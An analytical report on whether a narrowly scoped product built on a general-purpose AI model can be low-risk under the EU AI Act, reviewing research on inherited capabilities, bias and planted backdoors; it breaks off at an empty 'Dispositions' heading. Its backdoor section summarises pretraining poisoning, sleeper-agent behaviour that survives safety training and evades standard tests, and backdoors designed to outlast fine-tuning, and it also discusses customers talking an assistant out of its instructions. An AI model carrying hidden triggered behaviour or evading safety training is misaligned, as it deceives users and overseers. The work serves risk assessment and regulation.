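# Whether a low-risk AI system can reliably be built from high-risk general-purpose AI models

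## General-purpose models, the systems built on them, and how the AI Act sorts both

A general-purpose AI model (GPAI model) is trained broadly enough to perform many distinct tasks and be used in many different products. Familiar examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. A company that once needed a purpose-built AI system to answer its customers can now rent a general model and adapt it. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, described such models as building blocks for hundreds of single-purpose systems, such as e-commerce chatbots.

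Building a product on a general-purpose model saves a company a great deal of work, but it also gives the product many capabilities it doesn't need. The model inside a shop's chatbot may be able to write malicious software, even though the chatbot only has to know about parcels. Whether the shop can confine the model to parcels reliably enough for the product to count as low-risk is first a technical question. It is also a legal one, because how strictly the European Union's AI Act regulates a product depends mainly on the product's purpose.

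### From model to system

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus the code to run it. It becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components. Recital 97 of the Act, which the European Commission cites in its published answers to common questions about the Act, gives a user interface as an example.

Developers begin with pretraining. They gather a large body of text, often with code and images, and train a neural network to predict each next fragment of it, adjusting the weights after every batch to reduce errors. They don't choose individual tasks for the model to learn. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper, a contract or a Python script takes some grasp of the subject, so the model develops these skills together in the same set of weights, including skills the developers may not want. Developers can leave some material out of the data,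 but pretraining is meant to produce broad abilities.

A pretrained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, the developer trains it further on sample conversations and on ratings of its own answers. In this phase, the developer also does safety training by rewarding the model for declining certain requests. Safety training changes when the model displays a skill, but it does not normally aim to remove the skill.

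The finished model then reaches other companies in one of two ways. With an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer's software sends text there and gets text back. The developer can log the traffic, cut off abusers and keep changing the model, while the customer, as Küspert and colleagues point out, may have only limited means to evaluate or retrain it. With downloadable weights, the customer needs its own computing power but can inspect and alter every parameter, and the developer loses control over how the model is used and changed. The examples Küspert and colleagues give, GPT-3.5 and Stable Diffusion, are now dated, but control is still divided in the same way.

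From here the work belongs to the downstream provider, the company that builds a system on the model. Take an online retailer that wants an assistant for deliveries and returns. The retailer is invented, but its parts list is ordinary. The assistant runs on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, and the retailer reaches that model through an API. Around it the retailer puts:

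- instructions, a block of text (the system prompt) that goes to the model ahead of every customer's message, sets out the returns policy and directs the model to turn away other subjects;
- perhaps some fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, in this case old customer-service chats;
- filters, separate programs that check the customer's message on the way in and the answer on the way out;
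- tools, meaning functions the model can call, to look up an order, print a return label or issue a refund;
- permissions, which limit those tools, for instance to the logged-in customer's own orders and to refunds below €50.

Most of this is meant to confine a general model to a limited task. Tools instead add to what the system can do, since without them the model could only produce text. They also make the assistant what the industry calls an AI agent. The Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission holds that the ordinary rules for systems and models cover them.

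Fine-tuning is the only item on the list that changes the model's weights, while the others are added around the model. If the retailer hasn't fine-tuned the model, a customer's message that passes the input filter reaches the same general model that writes code in someone else's product.

### The Act's definitions

The AI Act's definitions are in Article 3, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the official wording. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A system can therefore be low-risk because harm is unlikely or because the harm would be small, and an argument for one does not establish the other.

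A system's intended purpose (Article 3(12)) is the use the provider intends for it, including the setting and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions for use, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Our retailer is both, because it built the assistant it uses. If it had bought the assistant from a software firm, that firm would be the provider and would write the documents that define the intended purpose.

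Reasonably foreseeable misuse (Article 3(13)) is use that departs from the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a customer might get the assistant to do his homework, or his shopping agent might feed the assistant strange text.

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies however the developer brings the model to market, but it excludes models still in research or prototyping before release.

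The Act defines systemic risk more narrowly than the phrase suggests (Article 3(65)). First, the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced GPAI models. Second, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Third, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that contain it. This third condition shows that the drafters accepted that products can inherit risk from models. But on a plain reading, a flaw that weaker models share, such as making up a returns policy, would fail the first condition even if it reached many shops.

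A GPAI system (Article 3(66)) is based on a GPAI model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", whether people use it directly or build it into something else. ChatGPT is a clear example. The retailer's assistant is harder to classify because its purpose is narrow, but the definition depends on capability, and the assistant arguably still has that capability if a customer can talk it into drafting a cover letter. The answer matters little to the retailer, because the label does not by itself move a system into a stricter class.

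### Two tracks

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk. The Council and the European Parliament added the chapter on GPAI models during the negotiations. One reason for such a chapter was that, as Küspert and colleagues complained at the time, EU product law assumes that every product has an intended purpose, while a GPAI model by definition has no settled one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, summarizes the resulting law as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

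The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four risk levels for AI systems. The highest covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which must meet strict requirements on matters such as risk management, logging and human oversight. The third covers systems with transparency duties, including chatbots. The fourth covers all other systems, which have no requirements specific to their level. When the Commission was preparing the proposal, it estimated that this last group made up 85 per cent of all AI systems.

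Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk in two cases. The first is when it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment (medical devices and lifts are examples). The second is when it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* presents these rules as a checklist of six questions, none of which concerns the underlying model. The checklist begins with whether something is an AI system and what its intended purpose is.

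The Act's rules for GPAI models, unlike its rules for systems, don't depend on intended purpose. Every provider of a GPAI model has some documentation and disclosure duties, and providers of models that carry systemic risk have heavier ones. A model falls into this second group if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 51 presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total arithmetic. The Commission can also designate models as carrying systemic risk on other grounds, and it says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Under recital 97, a company that builds its own model into its own product has the duties for models in addition to those for systems.

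The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now makes a notable exception to sorting systems by purpose. It bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such material. A provider also breaks it if the system's design, training or capabilities make that output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. Recital 12 of the amendment lists possible safeguards, from data cleaning and refusal training to prompt design and output filters, which together cover nearly all the stages from model to system. These safeguards don't have to work every time to be adequate, but they must match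 the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

### Where the retailer's assistant falls

The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk and some general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as having systemic risk, using different criteria for each. It has no category called "high-risk model" or "low-risk system". In plain language, a high-risk model is one whose capabilities, defects or dispositions could cause serious harm if they took effect, whether or not it reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk. A low-risk system is one that is unlikely to do serious harm. The Act's classes are at best a proxy for whether a model or system is high-risk or low-risk in this plain sense.

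The assistant is clearly not high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, credit scoring, law enforcement, migration and the courts, but not deliveries and returns. Nor is the assistant a safety component, because the European Union's amendment expressly excludes systems that serve only user assistance, service efficiency or convenience, provided that their failure would not endanger anyone. The retailer also presents the assistant as suitable for only one job, so it is not affected by a dispute about broadly marketed systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines as presuming that such systems have high-risk purposes.

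The remaining duties concern transparency. Article 50(1) requires the provider to design the assistant so that customers know they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm William Fry notes that the Commission's guidelines list chatbots as an example and that the exception for obvious cases is narrow. Because the assistant generates text, the duty in Article 50(2) to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way appears to apply to it too. The prohibitions and a mild duty to support the AI literacy of staff also apply, as they do to any provider or deployer. The rules for the retailer's class do not require it to test what else the model can do.

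If the retailer's personnel department used the same model, through the same API, to sort job applications, that system would be high-risk because recruitment is in Annex III. The two products would have identical weights and differ only in purpose. Similarly, if the retailer replaced its frontier model with a far weaker or far more dangerous one, the assistant's risk category would not change.

### The dates now in force

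The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The European Union's amendment of 8 July 2026, in force since 27 July, moved several of them. The stages that matter most are these:

- 2 February 2025: the definitions and the first eight prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of GPAI model providers. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027.
- 2 August 2026: most other rules, including Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine model providers.
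- 2 December 2026: the new prohibition on intimate and child sexual abuse material. Generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 must also mark their output by this date.
- 2 December 2027: the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III.
- 2 August 2028: the same requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I.

The rules for general-purpose models already apply, but the high-risk requirements for systems do not. Even the tool that sorts job applications does not have to meet them until December 2027. They were delayed mainly because the technical standards are late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), companies should not count on a further extension, since the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The article, dated 20 November 2026, also reports that the Commission had not yet adopted its final guidelines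 on what counts as high-risk.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. Recital 39 of the amendment makes the exemption for older systems conditional on an unchanged design, but it does not address whether a new version of the model, delivered through the API, would count as a change if the rest of the product stayed the same.

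## The argument premise by premise

The AI Act lets the retailer ignore most of what its model can do. This is a problem only if the model's risks carry over into the product and the retailer cannot remove them. While the Act was being negotiated, campaigners and think tanks told lawmakers that this happens. They had different risks in mind, and they were mostly arguing about who should carry the legal duties. They did not go as far as claiming that nobody can reliably build a low-risk product on a high-risk model.

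### Early statements

The starting point is about as old as the Commission's proposal. In 2021 Belgium remarked, in written comments to the Council of the EU, that users can repurpose AI systems. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, turned this into an argument. It said that hundreds of products are built on a few general models, so one flaw in a model can become a flaw in all of them, and the companies that integrate the model can't understand the full risks. Its examples were GPT-3's bias against Muslims, extremist text, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told a person to commit suicide. It also cited a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that downstream companies might find it technically impossible to make a general model comply with the high-risk rules. But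 the institute proposed an independent assessment of the general model, which it expected to reduce the burden on companies with narrower products. It evidently thought such products were feasible if the general model was assessed first.

In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group on the social effects of AI, published the most sharply worded version of this argument in a brief with more than 50 signatories. *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Kak, West and colleagues, 2023) grants that writing poetry is a benign task compared with screening résumés, but argues that the model brings certain harms to both: hate speech, biased views absorbed from the training data, and private details, such as phone numbers, that the model memorises and repeats. According to the brief, these risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application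 layer", meaning by the company that builds the product.

The brief cites research showing that models do these things, but it describes no case in which a downstream company tried to correct a model and failed. Its reasons are mostly that the company can't inspect the training data and doesn't know where the developer's tests have gaps. Mehtab Khan, who co-wrote the brief, also says in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) that a regulator who looks only at applications misses earlier decisions, such as which data to collect. These are good reasons to doubt that the company can find a fault, but weaker reasons to think it can't catch the fault's effects.

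Three months later, the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung repeated the claim. In *Governing General Purpose AI*, Maham and Küspert (2023) wrote that products keep core structural elements of the underlying model and inherit its risks, and that downstream developers can't manage those risks effectively. They cite the AI Now brief for the last point, so it doesn't count as separate evidence. The brief's own example of a structural dependency is integration with the developer's cloud infrastructure, which is a very different problem from hate speech. Maham and Küspert did add a wider list of risks. It covers unreliability, including accidents with models that pursue the wrong goal, and misuse for cybercrime, biological weapons or political manipulation. It also covers harms to society such as the concentration of economic power, but these hardly fit the argument, since they don't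 come from anything in one product's weights.

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute added chemical, biological and cyber weapons to its list, as well as harm that a model causes inadvertently because of "technical alignment failures" (Brakel and Uuk, 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). Brakel and Uuk wanted developers to deal with harms at the source and to check what their customers were really using the models for.

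People working on technical standards were more careful. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists most of the argument in separate entries: general models often have abilities beyond the intended use; users can bring these out through input alone, on purpose or by accident; harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training; and a test can miss a capability because the model declines to show it. The paper also lists countermeasures and draws no general conclusion. Hadrien Pouget and Ranj Zuhdi, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), said it "remains uncertain" how far downstream developers can mitigate problems such as bias through fine-tuning and other techniques. That wording was probably fairer in 2024 than AI Now's "cannot".

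### The argument in five premises

Put together, and pushed to the conclusion that these writers stopped short of, the argument runs:

1. A system inherits the capabilities, defects and dispositions of the model inside it.
2. Narrowing suppresses these but does not remove them.
3. What narrowing suppresses can return, through foreseeable use, misuse or a later change.
4. The downstream provider cannot verify that it will not return.
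5. A system is reliably low-risk only if someone has removed the risk or verified its absence.

Therefore nobody can reliably build a low-risk system from a high-risk model.

The model inside the retailer's delivery assistant can write malicious software. An instruction in the system prompt to stick to parcels doesn't remove that ability from the weights. A customer may persuade the model to ignore the instruction, or the developer may release a new version that follows the prompt less closely. The retailer only rents access to the model, so it can test some questions but can't rule out either failure. By premise 5, the assistant is therefore not reliably low-risk.

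The phrase "capabilities, defects and dispositions" covers cases that behave differently. A capability such as writing malware does harm only when someone draws it out, so premise 3 matters a great deal. The narrowing may leave a defect such as bias untouched, in which case the defect affects ordinary conversations from the first day and is easier to measure. A disposition, such as a tendency to deceive, may show only in situations the tester didn't think of, so premise 4 matters most for dispositions. Kak and colleagues wrote mainly about defects, so extending their argument to malware or deception requires new evidence.

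### Does the conclusion follow?

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the risk is still in the system. According to premise 4, the provider hasn't verified that the risk is absent. The conclusion then follows by premise 5. Premise 3 isn't a formal step in this argument, but premise 5 depends on it. If suppressed abilities never came back, suppression would be as good as removal, and premise 5 would be false.

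The smaller of the argument's two gaps is that premise 4 covers only the downstream provider, while premise 5 allows for verification by anyone. The model's developer, which has far more access than the downstream provider, might do the checking, or an independent laboratory might. Closing the gap requires the much stronger premise that nobody can verify the absence of the risk. The Future of Life Institute could not have accepted that premise, because its proposal relied on third-party assessment.

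The large gap is in premise 5, which leaves out a third way to make a system low-risk: leave the capability where it is and block its consequences. For a capability that somebody has suppressed, the Act's definition of risk comes roughly to:

risk ≈ P(it returns) × P(it causes harm, given that it returns) × severity of the harm

Premises 1 to 4 are all about the first factor. The retailer can also work on the other two. If ordinary software outside the model enforces the €50 limit, no single refund can cost more, whatever is in the weights. (A customer could still collect many small refunds, so the retailer needs a cap on the total as well.)

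Safety engineers in other fields already work with components they can't fully vouch for. The Carnegie Endowment analysis gives the example of IEC 62304, a standard for medical-device software. A manufacturer may build in off-the-shelf software but must assess its safety. If the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the manufacturer must add controls, a detailed risk analysis and tests of its own.

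Premise 5 therefore needs a third option, "or blocked its consequences". With that change, the conclusion follows only if we add a sixth premise, that the downstream provider cannot block the consequences either. This premise is plainly false for some products. For example, the retailer might use the same frontier model only to sort incoming messages into five folders, with a few lines of ordinary code that discard any output except the five folder names. The model could still write malware, but the code would discard it before it reached anyone, so the worst likely outcome is a misfiled complaint.

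The sixth premise is harder to dismiss in the case of the delivery assistant. A cap works on refunds because they are numbers, but the assistant also writes free text to strangers, and no equally simple rule separates a harmful paragraph from a harmless one.

### What "reliably" can mean

A good deal of the disagreement comes from three different readings of one word.

On the least demanding reading, "reliably" means on average, across the customers the assistant actually meets. Premise 3 doesn't rule out this kind of reliability, because "can return" doesn't specify how often. If the instructions fail in one conversation out of 100,000 and the retailer has a million conversations a year, there will be ten failures a year, most of them probably somebody getting help with homework. Many shops would call this reliable, and I think that fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

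Reliability against a determined adversary is much harder, because the adversary can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success may be higher, although the retailer can lock accounts to limit the number of attempts. On this reading of reliability, "can return" is enough for premise 3. How much danger a successful attack on the delivery assistant adds is a separate question. It adds little if the attacker can get the same malware just as easily elsewhere.

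On the remaining reading, "reliably" means that the provider can demonstrate the system's reliability to a regulator. The argument then depends almost entirely on premise 4, since an assistant could be perfectly safe and still fail for lack of evidence. The EU's 2026 ban on AI-made intimate images combines this reading with the one about averages, since it requires proof but accepts a sufficiently low likelihood.

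People easily switch between these readings. Abel Dantas, who sits on the Advisory Forum that the Commission consults about the Act, argues in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that model providers can block access to dangerous abilities when they want to. His evidence is that ChatGPT won't explain how to build a bomb, although it has the ability to, because its developer trained it to refuse. That may be true for ordinary users. But a model that keeps the ability and is trained to refuse is also a clear example of premise 2, and the example doesn't show what happens when somebody spends a week trying to get around the refusal.

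### Three conclusions of different strength

The strong conclusion, as given in the reconstruction, is that no reliably low-risk system can contain a high-risk model. The message sorter is a counterexample, so the strong conclusion is false.

A more interesting middle conclusion is that a system which writes free text or uses tools is not reliably low-risk unless something outside the model limits what it can do. This covers the delivery assistant and most chatbots and agents. Logic alone can't settle whether the conclusion holds, because that depends on how well narrowing works in practice and what tests can establish. The conclusion looks strongest when an adversary is trying to make the system misbehave, and weakest when reliability is judged by average behavior.

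The weak conclusion is that a stated purpose is not, by itself, sufficient evidence that a system is low-risk. This conclusion requires few assumptions. Writing "deliveries and returns" in a manual doesn't change the model's weights, so if the system keeps the model's capabilities, the manual isn't enough to establish that they are harmless.

The industry's objections apply to the strong conclusion but mostly not to the weak one. In 2022 the software industry association BSA opposed rules that would cover general-purpose AI regardless of use, because many of its uses are low-risk. Google (2023) told EU negotiators that safety depends on the specific way an application uses a general model. The message sorter and the delivery assistant support this claim, since they share a model but differ in risk. But if Google is right, an inspector has to examine the application and can't rely on a statement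 of its purpose.

The weak conclusion also doesn't show that the Act has put the retailer's assistant in the wrong class. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislator set the Act's risk levels by assessing risk in the abstract. The assistant's class therefore reflects a judgement about deliveries as a kind of use, not a measurement of this particular assistant. It is still unclear how much legal weight a declared purpose carries. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it unsettled whether authorities may look past the provider's description to how people actually use an agent.

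### Narrow systems that are not low-risk

The argument can leave the impression that a truly narrow system would be a safe one. Two cases count against this.

A hiring filter built on a small, weak model that can only score job applications has no hidden skills for anyone to draw out, and premises 2 and 3 barely apply to it. But it can still keep people from getting jobs if its scores are biased, which is why recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list. Limiting the output, which worked for the message sorter, doesn't help here because the single word "reject" is enough to do the harm.

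ESM3 is a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a description of a protein, such as a stretch of its amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. By repeating this, a biologist can design proteins that don't exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, while users access the versions with 7 and 98 billion through an API with safety filters.

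*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) compares these abilities with the seven steps needed to carry out a biological attack. It judges that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. These judgements are subjective ratings based on the model's documentation, not measurements, and the paper acknowledges that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. ESM3 may therefore not be a high-risk model, but the paper shows more convincingly that the Act's rules for dangerous models would probably not cover it either way.

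A model can carry systemic risk under the Act only if it is a GPAI model. Under the indicative test in the Commission's guidelines, a GPAI model must have been trained with more than 10^23 operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with proteins and takes no human language at any stage. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition. Yet recital 98 of the Act supports counting ESM3 as a GPAI model, since it treats models with at least a billion parameters and broad self-supervised training as general. In their 2024 catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues also counted a versatile model confined to biology as general-purpose. Three of them co-wrote the ESM3 paper, which came out after the guidelines and finds that ESM3 does not appear to be meaningfully regulated.

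Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 training operations for the smallest ESM3, which would put it well over the guidelines' compute threshold. But the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for its 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they report. The published figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it belongs to that version, the smallest model, which anyone can download, fails the compute test as well as the language test. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, has questioned whether training compute is a sufficient or even necessary sign of a model's risk, and a small model that designs proteins illustrates that concern.

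Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, revise the guidelines, and designate ESM3 by its own decision, which Article 51 allows below the compute threshold. Legislators could also amend the Act so that a model no longer has to be general to be classified as carrying systemic risk.

The delivery assistant is the reverse of both cases, with a narrow job and a very broad model. The hiring filter is dangerous because of the decision it informs, and ESM3, if it is dangerous, is so because of what it was built to do. Only the assistant's danger comes from abilities that the product doesn't need, so it is the case that tests the five premises.

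## What a system inherits from its model

In the experiments, capabilities, defects and dispositions carry over from model to product in different ways, although the argument's first premise makes no distinction between them. A product keeps its model's skills almost by default but keeps social bias only under certain conditions. Whether it keeps a planted backdoor depends on details that the company building the product usually can't see.

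### Capabilities

If the retailer writes only a system prompt, the delivery assistant's model keeps all its skills because its weights don't change, though customers may not be able to use all of those skills.

Fine-tuning does change the weights, and it could in principle overwrite a skill. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a small piece of mathematics to explain why it may leave a lot alone. Take the simplest kind of model, a linear classifier, which multiplies an input x by its weights w to get a score. Training on an example x with the label y moves the weights by an amount proportional to

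(σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ turns the score into a probability. The bracket is a single number, so each step moves the weights only along the direction of x. If the company has fewer examples than the input has dimensions, some directions lie at right angles to every example. Fine-tuning never changes the weights in those directions, and whatever the classifier had learned there stays.

A language model isn't linear, and its skills share weights, so training on chats about parcels may well damage its chemistry skills by accident. But nothing in the chats specifically trains the model to lose those skills. This is consistent with studies reviewed in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which suggest that pretrained models already have most of their eventual abilities and that fine-tuning mainly brings these out. In one study, 1,000 good examples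 were enough to do so. The paper also cites evidence that deeper fine-tuning can alter a model's internal workings, so a fine-tuned product is very likely but not certain to inherit its model's capabilities.

### Social bias

The 2023 AI Now brief claimed that companies building products on a model couldn't effectively mitigate its biases. A 2022 experiment had suggested that much of the bias comes from those companies' own data.

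Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested what they call the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes from pretraining turn into harmful behavior in the products that other people fine-tune. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, for two tasks. The first was to guess a person's occupation from an online biography, using more than 400,000 biographies with the pronouns deleted. The second was to flag toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

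In one study, researchers altered a language model before fine-tuning it as a classifier. They added random noise to its word representations, applied a method that reduces biased associations, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. The resulting classifiers showed much the same biases as those built from the unaltered model. No matter how strongly the researchers applied the debiasing method, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

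A regression showed that this was because the fine-tuning data affected bias more than the pretrained model did. When the share of "she" biographies within an occupation rose by 10 per cent, the classifier's success with women relative to men rose by 6.5 per cent. Reducing the pretrained model's bias by as much as debiasing had for nurses changed that ratio by only 0.5 per cent. The pretrained model had more effect in the toxicity task than in the biography task, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

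A company controls its own data, but balancing that data may not remove the bias. When Steed and colleagues balanced the biographies so that both pronouns were equally common in each occupation, the classifier's biases hardly changed. Changes of this kind sometimes helped, but only in models without pretraining. Pretraining therefore did affect the classifier's biases, though not in the simple way the hypothesis predicts.

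Salman and colleagues found clearer inheritance in image classifiers. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model for new tasks whose pictures had no squares. When they put the square on a test picture, the new classifier made more mistakes than one pretrained without the squares. The effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer. They also scattered squares evenly through the new training data, so that the square no longer predicted anything. This removed the bias when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer.

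The same thing happened with less artificial biases. A model that had learned from pictures of mostly old men and young women still tended to judge men as old after the team retrained its last layer on a balanced set of faces. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. They stayed sensitive to such shapes after fine-tuning for a task without tennis balls, while models trained from scratch on that task were not sensitive to them.

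Differences in training data help reconcile the two papers. Steed's classifiers were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples of the subject at issue, occupations and the people who hold them, while most of Salman's new training data contained nothing about yellow squares. The linear classifier results suggest that new data override old associations only on the subjects they cover. The face results show that even good coverage may not be enough to override them when most of the network stays frozen.

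A company that only writes a prompt has no new training data. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Bias after Prompting*, using four language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and measured how much more often a model picks each occupation when the pronoun is "he". They measured this in both the model's raw next-word predictions and its answers to a task prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94. In a different task, the lowest correlations for religion, nationality and sexual orientation were between 0.42 and 0.69. None of the debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently.

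A high correlation means the pattern of bias stays the same, but its size can still change. With a plain task prompt, the average bias of Llama 3 70B fell from 22 to 10 per cent, while Falcon 40B's fell only from 29 to 28. The paper gives identical prompted results for its other two models, which looks like a copying error. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, but since both measurements use the same weights, it would be odd if the results were unrelated.

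Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, come closer to a causal test on recent models. They retrained three small models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06. They then fine-tuned the models to predict income, employment and creditworthiness. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the finished classifier had a smaller gender disparity than one built from the original model.

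Reducing the model's bias also reduced bias in the classifiers built from it, but often not by much. In the income task, the Llama model predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by a margin of 0.308 without the treatment and 0.303 with it. The treatment reduced the model's own bias nearly tenfold but shrank this disparity by less than 2 per cent, presumably because the classifier learned most of it from the income data. In the credit task, the same measure got worse.

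A model can also acquire bias after pretraining. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews a study in which instruction-tuned models favored female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in the base models. Another study in the review found little prejudice when a text named a person's race, but a good deal when the text was in African American English. The retailer's customers write in their own dialects, and a quick check with explicit racial labels could miss this kind of bias.

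How much bias a system inherits from its model therefore depends on how the company adapts the model. A company that only prompts its model should expect the product to show the model's pattern of bias, but has to measure how strong that bias is. If the company fine-tunes on plenty of relevant data, that data may explain most of the product's bias. AI Now's "cannot" was too strong as a general claim, although it's closer to the truth for a retailer that can only write a system prompt.

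### Planted backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a model and that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. One way to plant a backdoor is through training data, because developers collect text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Gipiškis and colleagues note that datasets this large are very hard to filter for poisoned or incorrect text.

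In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text an attacker would have to plant. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behavior, producing gibberish in response to a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

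For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of similar length. If the new result extends to frontier models, which are far larger than any in the experiment, a developer can't rely on the volume of its data to dilute an attack.

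Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes its finding that hidden behaviors can persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behavior. Adversarial training may teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team found that backdoors persisted more in larger models but had not planted them during pretraining.

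That left no convincing case of a backdoor that entered during pretraining and survived all later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) now reports one in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, and the several stages of later training were clean. The backdoor reached the finished agent when the poisoned text was written one way, but was much weaker when it was written another way. The poisoned models almost never showed the planted behavior on ordinary requests and scored about as well as a clean model on standard tests, so such tests would be unlikely to expose the backdoor.

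The paper's main measure sets a low bar for attacks, counting one as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works. A backdoor that responded to its trigger only once in 20 attempts would score about 80 per cent. This may still be fair for a public chatbot, since an attacker can try repeatedly.

A downstream company's own fine-tuning has mixed effects on backdoors. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* found that it sometimes erased a backdoor, sometimes weakened it or left it in place, and sometimes rerouted the behavior. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that write software and found that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive a customer's harmless training. Salman and colleagues did remove their yellow square by retraining, but they knew what it looked like, and the retailer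 wouldn't.

The researchers planted the backdoors in all these experiments, so the results show what a supply chain could pass on but don't estimate how often this happens. If the retailer's rented model contains a backdoor, the assistant has it too. The damage the backdoor could do depends largely on what the retailer lets the assistant do.

### Dispositions

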